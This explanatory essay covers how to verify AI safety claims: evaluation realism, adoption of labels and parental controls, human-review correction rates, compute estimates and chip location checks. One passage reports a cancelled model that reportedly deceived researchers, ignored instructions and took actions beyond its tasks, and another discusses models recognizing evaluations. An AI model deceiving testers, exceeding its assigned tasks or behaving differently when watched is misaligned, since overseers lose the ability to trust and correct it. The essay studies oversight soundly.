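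Even a well-run evaluation may test a different setup from the one people use. A developer might test a model without its filters to find out the worst it can do, and then release it with filters. The result would overstate the product's danger. If the developer tested the model without a web browser and added one later, the result might understate it. Both tests could be useful as long as the developer explains what it tested.

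Customers can also change a model by *fine-tuning* it, or training it further for a particular job. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) warn that this can remove safety behavior even if the new training data is harmless, and that most well-intentioned developers probably don't know this. A hospital that fine-tuned a model on appointment notes could unintentionally make the model less likely to refuse harmful requests.

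*The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that harmless fine-tuning often about doubled the number of adversarial requests that Gemma-3-1B-IT, a very small Google model, complied with. The effect depended on the language and the model, and it may be different in the much larger models behind popular chatbots.

*Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* reports that removing prompts for the model to reflect on its own thinking eliminated evaluation awareness, including in capable models. A tester whose standing instructions differ from the product's could therefore get a different result.

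A developer can update an AI model a week after testing it, whereas a flexible-fuel truck keeps its original fuel system. The simplest check is to compare the model version, standing instructions, filters and tools in the evaluation report with those in the current product. If any of these differ, someone should rerun at least part of the evaluation. Fraser and colleagues found that trivial changes in procedure can shift safety scores, so testers should repeat each test several times before concluding that an update made a model more or less safe.

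Developers also have a rough equivalent of the portable equipment that exposed Volkswagen. Before releasing a new model, they can test it on requests from ordinary users by taking a real conversation, removing the AI's last reply and having the new model write its own. But when Li and colleagues tried this, replacing several messages did not remove all traces of the original model from the conversations.

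### Whether the result changes a decision

An imperfect evaluation can still be useful if someone acts on it. On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). The company had planned to launch it in October and expected it to be much better at working without human help.

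*OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), which draws on a Wall Street Journal report, says the model failed to follow instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive researchers and took actions beyond its assigned tasks.

One way to check whether a company uses an evaluation is to look for a decision that the result changed. The company might cancel a model or add safeguards to it. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons.

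A company whose models are all safe would never need to cancel a release, so tests that have never changed a decision aren't necessarily for show. It is better for the company to say in advance which results would delay or stop a release. Outsiders can then compare the published results with that commitment, even if the model passes. If no possible result would have changed the company's plans, the evaluation is more like the fuel system of a flex-fuel truck that never runs on ethanol.

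A changed decision also doesn't prove that the test was accurate or that safety was the only reason for the change. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra earlier in September, so canceling its successor cost the company less than it would have cost a firm with nothing else to sell.

Still, the cancellation is good evidence that OpenAI's tests could stop a release. It doesn't meet Seth and Sankarapu's condition for changing their minds, because GPT-6.1 Astra misbehaved where its testers could see it. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (2026). If that model passed the same tests, it may be either safer or better at recognizing when it is being tested.

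## How to check that a safety feature is switched on and used

A developer can test exactly the version it sells and still learn little about the harm it prevents, because customers may leave the tested feature off. Optional safety features are the closest AI parallel to the flexible-fuel vehicle, which could run on E85 while nearly all owners kept buying gasoline. An inspector can follow such a feature through five stages:

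- *Built*: the feature exists and works in a test.
- *Available*: the people it is for can get it on their devices and types of account.
- *On by default*: it operates unless someone turns it off.
- *Used*: it operates in real accounts, posts or decisions.
- *Effective*: it reduces harm compared with not having the feature.

A feature that is built and available has nominal capability. Turning it on by default is the step toward actual use that a company controls most directly, and a regulator can check the default in minutes by opening a new account. This step isn't strictly necessary, because people can still turn on a feature that is off by default.

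### From 60 percent to 4.8 percent

In this invented example, a chatbot company builds a parental control that cuts a certain harm by 60 percent in the accounts where it is on. It is on in 8 percent of teenagers' accounts. Assume these accounts are typical, so that 8 percent of the harm would have happened in them without the control.

effect = share of the harm in accounts with the control on × reduction in those accounts

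This gives 0.08 × 0.60, or 4.8 percent. A rule that credits capability would credit the company with 60 percent, 12.5 times the actual effect. If the company turned the same control on by default and a tenth of families switched it off, the effect would be 0.90 × 0.60, or 54 percent.

The credit does more damage if it lets the company skip another measure. Suppose that, because it has built the control, the company may skip a measure that would have cut the harm by 20 percent in every account. Out of every 100 incidents, the skipped measure would have left 80, while the control leaves about 95. Teenagers therefore suffer 19 percent more incidents than they would have under the skipped measure, even though the company's record shows a 60 percent improvement.

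### Labels on AI-made images and video

Labeling a video as AI-made usually depends on two companies. The maker of the AI tool has to mark the file, and the platform where someone posts it has to read the mark and show the label.

Toolmakers can use a visible watermark, such as the small ghost icon that Snapchat puts on its AI images, according to *AI Watermarking* (2026). They can also use an invisible watermark, a slight change to the picture or sound that people don't notice but the right software can detect. Or they can attach *signed metadata*, a record of how the file was made, with a digital signature that exposes later tampering. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, produces the main standard for signed metadata. Metadata can hold more detail than a watermark, but it is easy to lose, since a screenshot copies the picture without it.

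The EU's AI Act splits the duties of marking and labeling AI-generated content between providers and deployers. Since August 2, 2026, providers have had to put machine-readable marks on what their systems generate, although systems already on the market had until December 2. Deployers have to label deepfakes visibly. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, they can't rely on the provider's hidden mark, because viewers must be able to notice the disclosure without a special tool. People who make deepfakes for personal, non-professional reasons don't count as deployers, so the law doesn't require them to label anything.

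A voluntary code tells providers how to comply. Signatories combine signed metadata with invisible watermarks, according to Cuatrecasas' *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026). They can rely on the code to show compliance, while other companies may face more requests for information. Signatories therefore get a modest compliance credit for marking files, however many viewers eventually see a label.

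The first requirements of California's AI Transparency Act also became operative on August 2. Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026) explains that providers must embed a hidden mark, offer users the option of a visible one, and supply a free detection tool. The rule on visible marks clearly requires a capability rather than its use, since a user who wants to deceive people can decline the mark. On September 30 the state extended the act to services with fewer than a million monthly users and rewrote many of its duties, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026). An earlier amendment, summarized in the California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act*, gave large platforms until January 1, 2027, to start detecting marks themselves.

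Researchers can test the platforms by posting AI-made files and counting how many get labeled. Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* reports a test of more than 200 images and videos in March 2026. *Drowning in AI Slop* (Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in September of 17 files from ten AI tools; 15 of the files carried detectable marks.

| Platform | Labeled in March 2026 | Labeled in September 2026 |
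|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 14% | 82% |
| LinkedIn | 67% | not tested |
| Pinterest | 67% | not tested |
| TikTok | about a third | 59% |
| X | not tested | 41% |
| YouTube | about half | 63% |

All three platforms that appear in both tests improved, and the EU and California duties began between the tests. The new laws may not be the cause, because the researchers used different AI tools in the two tests and the September figures come from only 8 to 17 files per platform.

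TikTok's failures are hard to excuse, because it says it reads C2PA metadata yet labeled neither of the two files from OpenAI's tools, both of which carried it. In the March test, Instagram recognized some images from Meta's own AI tool that LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube all missed, according to IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress*. A mark goes unused on platforms whose software doesn't read it, much as a car's flex-fuel capability goes unused in a town without an E85 pump.

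Platforms also remove marks. When Rijsbosch and colleagues downloaded their own posts, most of the original signals were gone, except those that Google's and OpenAI's verification tools look for. Someone who saves a video from one platform and posts it on another may therefore strip its metadata without meaning to.

Uploads by researchers are an easy test because nobody has tried to hide where the files came from. Rijsbosch and colleagues also examined 500 posts that other people had made. Some of these came from searches for subjects such as war, floods and Donald Trump, and among those they identified 43 deepfakes. Only 14 of the 43 (33 percent) had a platform label. They counted a post as artificial only if they saw clear signs, so they may have missed the most convincing fakes. Users may also miss the labels that exist, since about 40 percent of Instagram's AI labels appeared only in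 the post's description, where users had to click to find them.

Even when people see labels, the labels only partly work. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, showed people a deepfake in which a fictional official admits to taking a bribe. Without a warning, 86.5 percent judged him guilty because of the video. With a warning beforehand that the video was a deepfake, 47.1 percent still did. In a control group that saw a version with the confession drowned out by noise, the figure was 10.4 percent. The warning removed about half of the deepfake's influence.

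Some viewers believed the warning and relied on the confession anyway. The official was fictional, so they may have treated the video as part of a story rather than evidence. But a second deepfake, of a vegan influencer confessing to eating meat, produced similar results.

If a warning halves a deepfake's influence and platforms label a third of the deepfakes on risky subjects, labels remove about a sixth of the total influence. This rough estimate is probably too high, because it assumes that a small label works as well as a warning shown before the video. Labels can also mislead viewers. Clark and Lewandowsky found that calling a genuine video a deepfake cut the share who judged the official guilty from 89.7 to 65.8 percent, so a platform can't safely raise its score by labeling everything that looks suspicious.

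### Parental controls

Parental controls often require a parent to find them, set them up and persuade a teenager to cooperate. Snapchat's Family Center works only after a parent and a teenager link their accounts. In January 2024 Evan Spiegel, the head of Snapchat's owner, told a US Senate committee that about 20 million American teenagers used the app and about 400,000 had linked their accounts to a parent's. That is about 2 percent, well below the 8 percent in the invented example.

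Protections that are on by default reach far more people than those users must turn on themselves. In September 2024, Meta began moving teenagers on Instagram into accounts that are private by default and restrict who can message them. Users under 16 need a parent's permission to loosen these settings. In April 2025, Meta said that 97 percent of users aged 13 to 15 had kept the default restrictions.

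The two figures are for different features at different companies, so the gap between them doesn't measure the effect of a default. The permission requirement also makes Meta's settings harder to opt out of than an ordinary default. Still, the difference between 2 and 97 percent is too large to ignore when deciding what to credit.

OpenAI uses both approaches. Its ChatGPT for Teens gives eligible accounts stronger protections by default against content such as graphic violence, sexual roleplay and extreme dieting advice, according to TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards*. Family linking is separate and optional. eWeek's *OpenAI Just Changed How ChatGPT Works for Teens* explains that a linked parent can block access at certain hours or turn off features such as voice mode, but can't read the conversations. The teenager can end the link at any time, and the parent gets a notification.

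Some of the most important alerts work only if a family has chosen to link its accounts. OpenAI can message a linked adult about a possible self-harm concern. In July 2026 it added an alert for when it bans a teenager's account for violent activity, according to *Esittelyssä käytönvalvonta*, the Finnish edition of its page introducing parental controls. If few families link their accounts, these alerts would miss most of the teenagers they are meant for, even if they worked perfectly. A regulator would therefore need the number of linked accounts as well as the results of any test of the alerts.

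Default protections have a different weakness, because they apply only to accounts the company treats as teenagers'. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a company recognizes 70 percent of its teenage users and 97 percent of those keep the protections. The protections then cover about 68 percent of teenagers, and the published figure of 97 percent leaves out the teenagers the company took for adults.

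High use doesn't prove that the protections work. In August 2026 a New Mexico court ordered Meta to overhaul its safeguards for teenagers on Facebook and Instagram, including some that involve AI chatbots. TechRepublic notes that OpenAI doesn't guarantee that every response to a teenager will be appropriate.

### Human reviewers

Many AI rules rely on a person to catch the system's mistakes. The EU's AI Act splits this task for high-risk systems between the provider and the deployer. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively, which includes being able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The provider must also help them stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's recommendations.

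The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer to assign oversight to staff with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, to monitor the system, and to keep the logs it controls for at least six months. A provider could therefore meet its own duty by building an excellent override button, even if no customer's staff ever press it. Neither article specifies how many of the system's errors a reviewer should catch, and neither will apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

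It is tempting to measure oversight by how often reviewers override the system, but that figure is ambiguous. Suppose an AI system makes 1,000 decisions, 50 of them wrong, and reviewers override 50. They may have fixed every error, or they may have fixed ten and spoiled 40 good decisions. A better measure is

correction rate = wrong outputs that reviewers correct ÷ all wrong outputs

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms with the help of suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists chose the correct category about 80 percent of the time when the suggestion was right and about 20 percent of the time when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82 and 46 percent. Some of the errors may reflect difficult images, but even this group failed to correct more than half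 of the wrong suggestions.

Other experiments had similar results. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a 1999 study by Skitka and colleagues in which people doing aviation tasks followed automated advice they would not have come up with themselves, and cross-checked less when they had automation. It also cites a 2020 finding that dermatologists became less accurate when they saw an AI's wrong answer, so a reviewer can do worse with a faulty system than with none.

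These results may not carry over to ordinary work. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of programmers who supervise AI agents, notes that much of the research on oversight uses artificial checking tasks and much of the rest is conceptual. A radiologist in an experiment knows that no patient will suffer, while a reviewer at work may have hundreds of cases to clear before going home.

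Employers can measure their correction rate by planting known errors among the real cases and counting how many the reviewers catch. They would have to remove the planted cases before anyone acted on them. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) used this method on an AI reviewer that checked financial summaries written by another AI. Each summary contained either no error or one wrong figure, such as a number from another company's accounts. When the reviewer could look up only one line of the original accounts, it caught about a third of the errors.

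The experiment shows what planted errors can reveal, though it gives no direct evidence about people. In one comparison, the reviewer fixed the wrong figure in all 20 cases where it had looked up a line that exposed the error. It missed errors because it checked too little, not because it failed to recognize them. If human reviewers showed the same pattern, more time per case would help them more than a better explanation of the AI's output.

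The deployer is responsible for reviewers' time and incentives. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* argues that overriding the system should not harm reviewers' careers, as it might if managers judge them by the number of cases they finish. It also recommends including outputs known to be wrong in reviewers' training.

The AI Act requires two people to separately confirm each match made by a system that identifies people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces, with some exceptions for policing and border control. If each reviewer independently caught a hypothetical 40 percent of false matches, the pair would catch 64 percent. In practice they would probably catch fewer, because both are likely to miss the same false matches.

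Some laws relax their rules in exchange for human review, and they differ in how much review they require. In the EU, a publisher doesn't have to label AI-written text on matters of public interest if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. The Commission says that reviewing means examining the substance, and that checking the spelling doesn't count.

California's SB 947, a 2026 bill, would ban employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or fire someone. They could still rely primarily on the system, but only if a human "corroborates" its output (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026, *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*). If a manager agreed with all 500 recommendations in a year, the record alone would not show whether the system was excellent or the manager never checked its recommendations.

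### Choice and need

A company could defend an optional feature by arguing that low use reflects families' free choice. Families differ, and a control that only 8 percent of them want may greatly help that 8 percent. Those who switch it on may also need it most, in which case multiplying 60 percent by 8 percent understates its value.

The argument about need is sound in principle, and it is possible to test. In the invented example, the result depends on how much of the harm would have happened in the accounts with the control on:

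| Who switches the control on | Share of all harm in their accounts | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly careful families at low risk | 2% | 1.2% |
| Typical families | 8% | 4.8% |
| Mostly families at high risk | 40% | 24% |

If the control reached mainly high-risk teenagers, it would be five times as useful as the simple calculation suggests, but it would still fall well short of 60 percent. Optional controls may not reach these teenagers, though. A parent who has noticed a problem has a strong reason to set up a link, but a teenager in serious conflict with that parent has good reason to refuse. The company could find out by comparing how often safety concerns arose in accounts that were later linked and in accounts that were not.

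The argument about choice is a weaker defense of leaving protections off, because a default that people can change also respects their choices, and it protects those who never open the settings menu. But defaults burden people who don't want them, and they aren't right for every feature. Linking every teenager's account to a parent's would expose some teenagers to a hostile or abusive parent. For a feature like that, low use may be fine, and the company shouldn't have to increase it. The public still gets only the protection that the feature provides, so respect for choice doesn't justify recording 60 percent.

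### Features meant for rare use

For some features, a low rate of use is almost no evidence of a problem. An operator may press the stop button required by Article 14 once in five years, or never. The relevant measure is how often staff successfully stop the system when they need to. If a system malfunctioned four times last year and the staff stopped it only once, the button isn't being used effectively. If it never malfunctioned, there is no record of use to judge, and an inspector has to test readiness instead.

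Testing a shutdown procedure means running drills on the deployed system with the people who would be on duty, preferably without warning them. The inspector should time how long the staff take to notice the problem, find someone with the authority to act and bring the system to a safe halt. OpenAI's figure of 35 seconds for stopping a job's output is measured from when someone gives the order, so it excludes the time needed to notice the problem and find that person, which may be the slowest part.

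A perfect score in drills is also weaker evidence than it seems. A button that fails one time in ten would still work in 30 drills in a row about 4 percent of the time (0.9^30). Thirty clean drills are fairly good evidence that the failure rate is below 10 percent, but weak evidence that it is below 1 percent. Showing that equally well would take about 300 clean drills. Staff will also do better when they know a drill is coming than when they have to act without warning at night.

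California's free detection tool is another feature that can be useful even if few people use it. If one journalist checks a fake video of a politician and publishes the result, millions of people may benefit. A regulator could test the tool by giving it a few hundred files, some cropped or compressed, and counting the mistakes.

A company shouldn't be able to avoid questions about use just by calling a feature an emergency measure. Any one account will rarely need a parental alert about self-harm, but across millions of teenagers the need arises often, and the company can count how many times there was no linked adult to notify. The flex-fuel fleet, which the credit's defenders called insurance, would have done badly in a readiness test in 2002 because so few stations sold E85.

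## How to check a claim about computing power

Companies and legislators make three kinds of claims about computing power: how much a developer used to train a model, how much it has reserved for safety work, and what a chip or data center can report. Computing power looks easier to check than a parental control or a stop button, because anyone can add up operations or count chips, but good evidence for one of these claims can be no help with the others.

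### Counting the operations

A developer can estimate training compute from the size of the model and the amount of text it learned from. Engineers measure the text in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and the model's size in *parameters*, which are mostly its weights. For each token, the computer multiplies every parameter by an input and adds the result to a running total, which takes two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. So

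training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training a model with 500 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens of text takes 6 × (5 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13), or 4.5 × 10^25 FLOP. That is above the 10^25 threshold at which the EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk, and below the 10^26 threshold in the California, New York and Illinois laws.

The European Commission's examples fit this formula. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports one in which a model with 3.8 billion parameters, trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, used 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP.

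Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the formula should count only those. If the 500-billion-parameter model used 50 billion per token, its training compute would drop to 4.5 × 10^24, below the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

| Parameters used per token | Tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Highest threshold passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.8 billion | 3.3 trillion | 7.5 × 10^22 | None |
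| 50 billion | 15 trillion | 4.5 × 10^24 | 10^23 (EU, general-purpose model) |
| 500 billion | 15 trillion | 4.5 × 10^25 | 10^25 (EU, systemic risk) |
| 1.2 trillion | 15 trillion | 1.08 × 10^26 | 10^26 (US state laws) |

A developer can also calculate total computation from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips by the time they ran and the speed they actually reached. In another of the Commission's examples, a model took 370,000 hours of NVIDIA H100 chip time and used 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. Each chip therefore averaged about 490 trillion operations per second, roughly half an H100's peak speed. At the same speed, training the 500-billion-parameter model would take 10,000 chips about 107 days.

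The EU accepts either method but requires developers to record how they made the estimate, according to Mondaq's *European Commission issues guidelines for providers of general purpose AI models*. Developers must also notify the AI Office within two weeks of a model reaching 10^25 floating-point operations.

### What the number leaves out

Regulators use training compute as a proxy for what a model might be able to do. It doesn't include the compute used to run the model, although many models now do better on hard problems when they write out long reasoning first. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter per token, so a 1,000-token answer from the 500-billion-parameter model takes about 10^15 operations, and 100,000 tokens of reasoning take about 10^17. The longer reasoning may produce a much better answer, but the model's training compute is still 4.5 × 10^25 operations.

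Developers also keep finding ways to get more capability from each operation, through better data and training methods. A fixed threshold can therefore miss a new model that is more capable than an older one above it. The number of operations also contains no information about a model's filters, tools or users.

A compute threshold can also be too broad. PPC Land notes that a model trained for a narrow task can exceed 10^23 FLOP and still fall outside the EU's rules for general-purpose models. The Commission evidently didn't think compute alone could identify a general-purpose model, so it also looks at what the model can do.

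### Why regulators might keep it anyway

The best thing about training compute is that developers know it before they have a model to evaluate. They choose the model's size and the amount of text before training starts, so they can tell months in advance whether it will cross a threshold.

Computing power is also hard to misstate by a large factor. An honest estimate might be off by 30 percent, but that would still put the 4.5 × 10^25 model between about 3.2 and 5.9 × 10^25, well above the EU's threshold and well below the states'. If its developer reported 9 × 10^24 instead, that would account for only 21 of the 107 days on those 10,000 chips. The developer would need another explanation for the chip records, electricity bills and cloud invoices from the other 86 days. By comparison, the flex-fuel formula overestimated E85 use by a factor of more than 50, and no carmaker had to explain the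 difference.

An error matters more when a model is close to a threshold. If the estimate is 9 × 10^24 with an error of 30 percent, the true figure could be on either side of 10^25, and a regulator would need the underlying records to decide.

*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) discusses compute as an initial filter, alongside other measures such as capability evaluations and risk estimates. That role seems about right, because a filter only has to pick out the models that deserve a closer look. The EU's version also allows for mistakes. A developer can contest the presumption of systemic risk, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), and the Commission can designate a model that the presumption misses.

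The EU also counts compute used before the last stage of training. Developers often make a small, cheap model by *distillation*, which means training it on the outputs of a larger one. Technology's Legal Edge explains that the compute behind the larger model counts too, so the small model can't qualify as low-compute just because its own training was short.

### OpenAI's 20 percent

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a "Superalignment" team to work out how to control AI much more capable than people. It pledged to devote 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then to this work over the next four years.

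*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), a Fortune article based on unnamed sources familiar with the team's work, reports that the team never received that share. According to Quartz's summary of the article, OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips, and the team's budget never came close to 20 percent. OODA Loop relays a similar account from a member of the team. By the time the Fortune article appeared, OpenAI had disbanded the team, less than a year into its planned four years, after the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned. Leike said publicly that he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leadership about the company's core priorities.

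In 2026 the New Yorker put the team's actual share of computing power at around 1 to 2 percent, on OpenAI's oldest hardware, according to Tech Brew. OpenAI did not immediately respond to Quartz in 2024. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told the New Yorker that the company would still run "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects." That statement includes no figure that outsiders could check.

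The 1 to 2 percent may not be directly comparable with the 20 percent, because they may be shares of different totals. Suppose a company has 100,000 identical chips and promises a fifth of them, or 20,000, to its safety team. If it later owns 500,000, those 20,000 are only 4 percent of the total, but the company has still kept its word. OpenAI's pledge covered only the compute it had secured by July 2023, so a low share of a later total wouldn't prove a breach by itself. The refused requests and the team's early end are stronger evidence of one. OpenAI could have given the remaining compute to safety researchers elsewhere in the company, but it would have to publish records to show that.

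The age of the hardware also matters. If a safety team gets 20 percent of a company's chips, but those chips are a third as fast as the rest, the team has only about 8 percent of the computing power. So a checkable pledge has to specify an amount of computing power, a date for the total and a schedule for delivery. Someone also has to decide what counts as safety work, since a loose definition might include filters that stop a product from producing output that embarrasses the company.

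No law gave OpenAI a compliance credit for this pledge, so the shortfall didn't relax any other legal requirement. But if a regulator had accepted the announcement as evidence of how much computing power OpenAI used for safety, it would have credited the company with 10 to 20 times the reported share, assuming both percentages refer to the same total.

### Chips that can show where they are

The US restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, but smugglers get some through. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged this to senators on December 3, 2026. Once a chip has left the country, officials have no reliable way to learn where it ends up, so researchers and legislators have proposed that chips help verify their own location.

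IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an early think tank proposal, rates methods based on signal delay as the most promising. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains how they work. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a signal, the chip answers with a cryptographic proof of its identity, and the server times the reply.

Light travels about 300 kilometers in a millisecond. If a server in Kuala Lumpur sends a message to a chip and gets an answer 10 milliseconds later, the chip can be at most 1,500 kilometers away, because the signal has to travel there and back. The chip can't be in Beijing, which is more than 4,000 kilometers away. A slow answer is much weaker evidence of where the chip is, because a busy network can delay a signal from the building next door.

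The method would need fewer than 500 such servers for good accuracy worldwide, and NVIDIA could add the function by updating the chips' built-in software, according to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to tell whether a chip is in Malaysia or China, but not which of two neighboring data centers it is in. The method also doesn't show who is using the chip, and a customer in China can rent one in Malaysia over the internet.

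The chip industry has given conflicting answers about whether this is practical. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the proposed tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But Bill Foster, a congressman who cosponsored the bill, said NVIDIA's representatives had told him privately that "of course we can do this." Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that NVIDIA did not respond to a request to confirm this.

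### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would make the Commerce Department require a "chip security mechanism" for exported advanced AI chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version in March 2026. On December 3, Tim Scott, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach it and two other chip bills to the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Faisal describes Scott as the last lawmaker whose approval was needed. The act was close to becoming law, but as of December 4 Congress had not released the combined text.

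The Chip Security Act may not require a chip to report anything, despite the publicity about tracking. The Congressional Budget Office (2026) lists on-site audits, legal attestations and location trackers as possible mechanisms. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) points out that the committee's version treats these as alternatives and lets the Commerce Department choose. Either a signed statement from a company or a timed signal from a chip could therefore satisfy the requirement, although they are very different kinds of evidence.

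Rehman, a blogger who claims no legal expertise, also objects that the bill calls for "periodic" audits, because inspections must be random or at very short notice to be reliable. The objection is sound, though the department could choose to make the audits random.

The committee's text requires a mechanism that "enables reliable verification" of whether someone has diverted a chip. Taken literally, this requires only nominal capability, which an inspector could confirm at the factory. The mechanism can catch a smuggled chip only if it is also running in the data center and someone reads its reports and follows up when one is missing or shows the wrong place.

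The bill's supporters wanted to limit how much data the government reads. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which describes an earlier version, says that companies would run the checks and notify the government only after confirming a diversion. Nobody would monitor what customers compute, and the text rules out any requirement for a remote kill switch. These limits protect honest customers, but officials would depend on the seller to read its own data carefully, and a seller may not want to find out that a large customer is a smuggler.

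### From optional to required

NVIDIA has begun to move from offering the function to requiring it. In December 2025 it announced monitoring software for data centers, later named Fleet Intelligence, as an optional service that customers would install themselves. On November 30, 2026, NVIDIA said it would require the software for neoclouds (companies that rent out AI chips) outside the US. Customers can use it to verify the identity and location of their chips when the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security audits them.

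This requirement addresses use, so it goes further than a factory inspection could, but how much further is unclear. The software covers more than 100,000 chips, but Voltgrid News notes that NVIDIA didn't give the total number installed, so outsiders can't calculate the share covered. NVIDIA also didn't say when the requirement starts, which chips it covers, what happens to a company that refuses, or whether officials will see the data outside an audit.

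### What logs, attestation and inspection can verify

According to NVIDIA, the same software already lets a data center record how busy each chip is, how much power it draws, how hot it runs and what errors it produces. Logs like these can set an upper limit on how much compute a developer could have used for training. If a developer's 10,000 chips were busy for only 21 days, the developer can't have used 4.5 × 10^25 FLOP on them. But a busy chip looks much the same in these logs whether it is training a new model, answering customers or running a safety experiment, so they can't establish how much compute went into a particular model.

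*Hardware attestation* is a narrower check, in which the chip measures its own configuration and signs the result with a certificate stored on the device. A remote service compares the result with the values NVIDIA expects and returns a pass or a fail. The check runs daily or on demand. A pass is good evidence that the chip is genuine and that nobody has tampered with its built-in software, but it doesn't show what the chip has been computing.

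NVIDIA's service supports attestation only on the company's two newest generations of data center chips, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. For the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100, the service offers monitoring but not attestation, although researchers have demonstrated location checks on H100s. A rule that required attestation everywhere would therefore leave out many chips already in use, at least with this service.

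Inspection is the oldest and most direct method. An inspector can count the chips in a building and compare their serial numbers with the sales records, and NVIDIA says it will continue such checks at customers' sites. An inspection establishes only what was there that day, but it doesn't depend on customers' software, and it can show whether the logs cover every chip in the building.

An auditor who combined the three could be fairly confident about how many genuine chips a data center had and how heavily they were used. The auditor could then detect a training figure that was far too low for the model's size, provided the developer disclosed every data center it used. These checks would not have settled the dispute over OpenAI's 20 percent, because a chip's records don't show which team used it. To settle that, an auditor would need the company's internal records of who ran each job and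 a definition of safety work that the company had fixed in advance.

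## How to write a rule that credits use

A company has little reason to keep the records an auditor needs unless a rule rewards it for keeping them. The US government tried rewarding use on a large scale when it paid doctors and hospitals to use electronic health records, not just buy them. Adoption rose quickly, but some of the reported use never happened.

### Paying for "meaningful use"

Before Congress passed the Health Information Technology for Economic and Clinical Health (HITECH) Act in 2009, private insurers had tried giving doctors free computers, which the doctors put on their shelves, according to an essay on the medical blog KevinMD (2014). So Congress tied the act's payments to "meaningful use."

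*Medicare Paid Hundreds of Millions in Electronic Health Record Incentive Payments* (2017), an audit by the Department of Health and Human Services' Office of Inspector General, describes the incentives for doctors in Medicare, the federal insurance program for older people. A doctor who began in 2011 could get up to $18,000 in the first year and $43,720 over five years. The maximum fell to $23,520 for those who began in 2014, and those who began in 2015 got nothing. From 2015, Medicare also cut the fees it paid to doctors who didn't show meaningful use of electronic health records.

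Some of the measures doctors had to meet counted use directly, such as sending more than 40 percent of eligible prescriptions electronically. Others counted only capability. Doctors met one by enabling the software's drug-interaction checks, and another by testing once whether the system could exchange clinical information.

By September 2018 the government had paid $38.4 billion to about 547,000 providers, according to *Promoting Interoperability (PI) Program Active Registrations* (2018) from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which ran the program. About 5,000 hospitals received $21.8 billion of the money, an average of $4.3 million each.

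The share of hospitals with electronic records rose from 9.4 percent in 2008 to 83.8 percent in 2015, according to *Forecasting the Maturation of Electronic Health Record Functions Among US Hospitals*. The payments probably caused much of this increase. Julie Adler-Milstein and Ashish Jha compared hospitals that were eligible for the payments with hospitals that weren't. Fierce Healthcare reports that adoption among eligible hospitals grew by 3.2 percentage points a year before the program and 14.2 afterwards, while adoption among ineligible hospitals grew by 0.1 points a year before and 3.3 afterwards. If adoption would have sped up equally in both groups without the payments, the payments added about 7.8 points a year. Nobody could make this comparison for the flex-fuel credit, because every carmaker was eligible.

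### How use became a paper exercise

Doctors reported their own compliance, and CMS checked few of their documents. The HHS Office of Inspector General randomly sampled 100 of the 250,470 professionals whom Medicare had paid by June 2014 and found that 14 had not met the requirements. It estimated that Medicare had wrongly paid $729 million, about 12 percent of the total.

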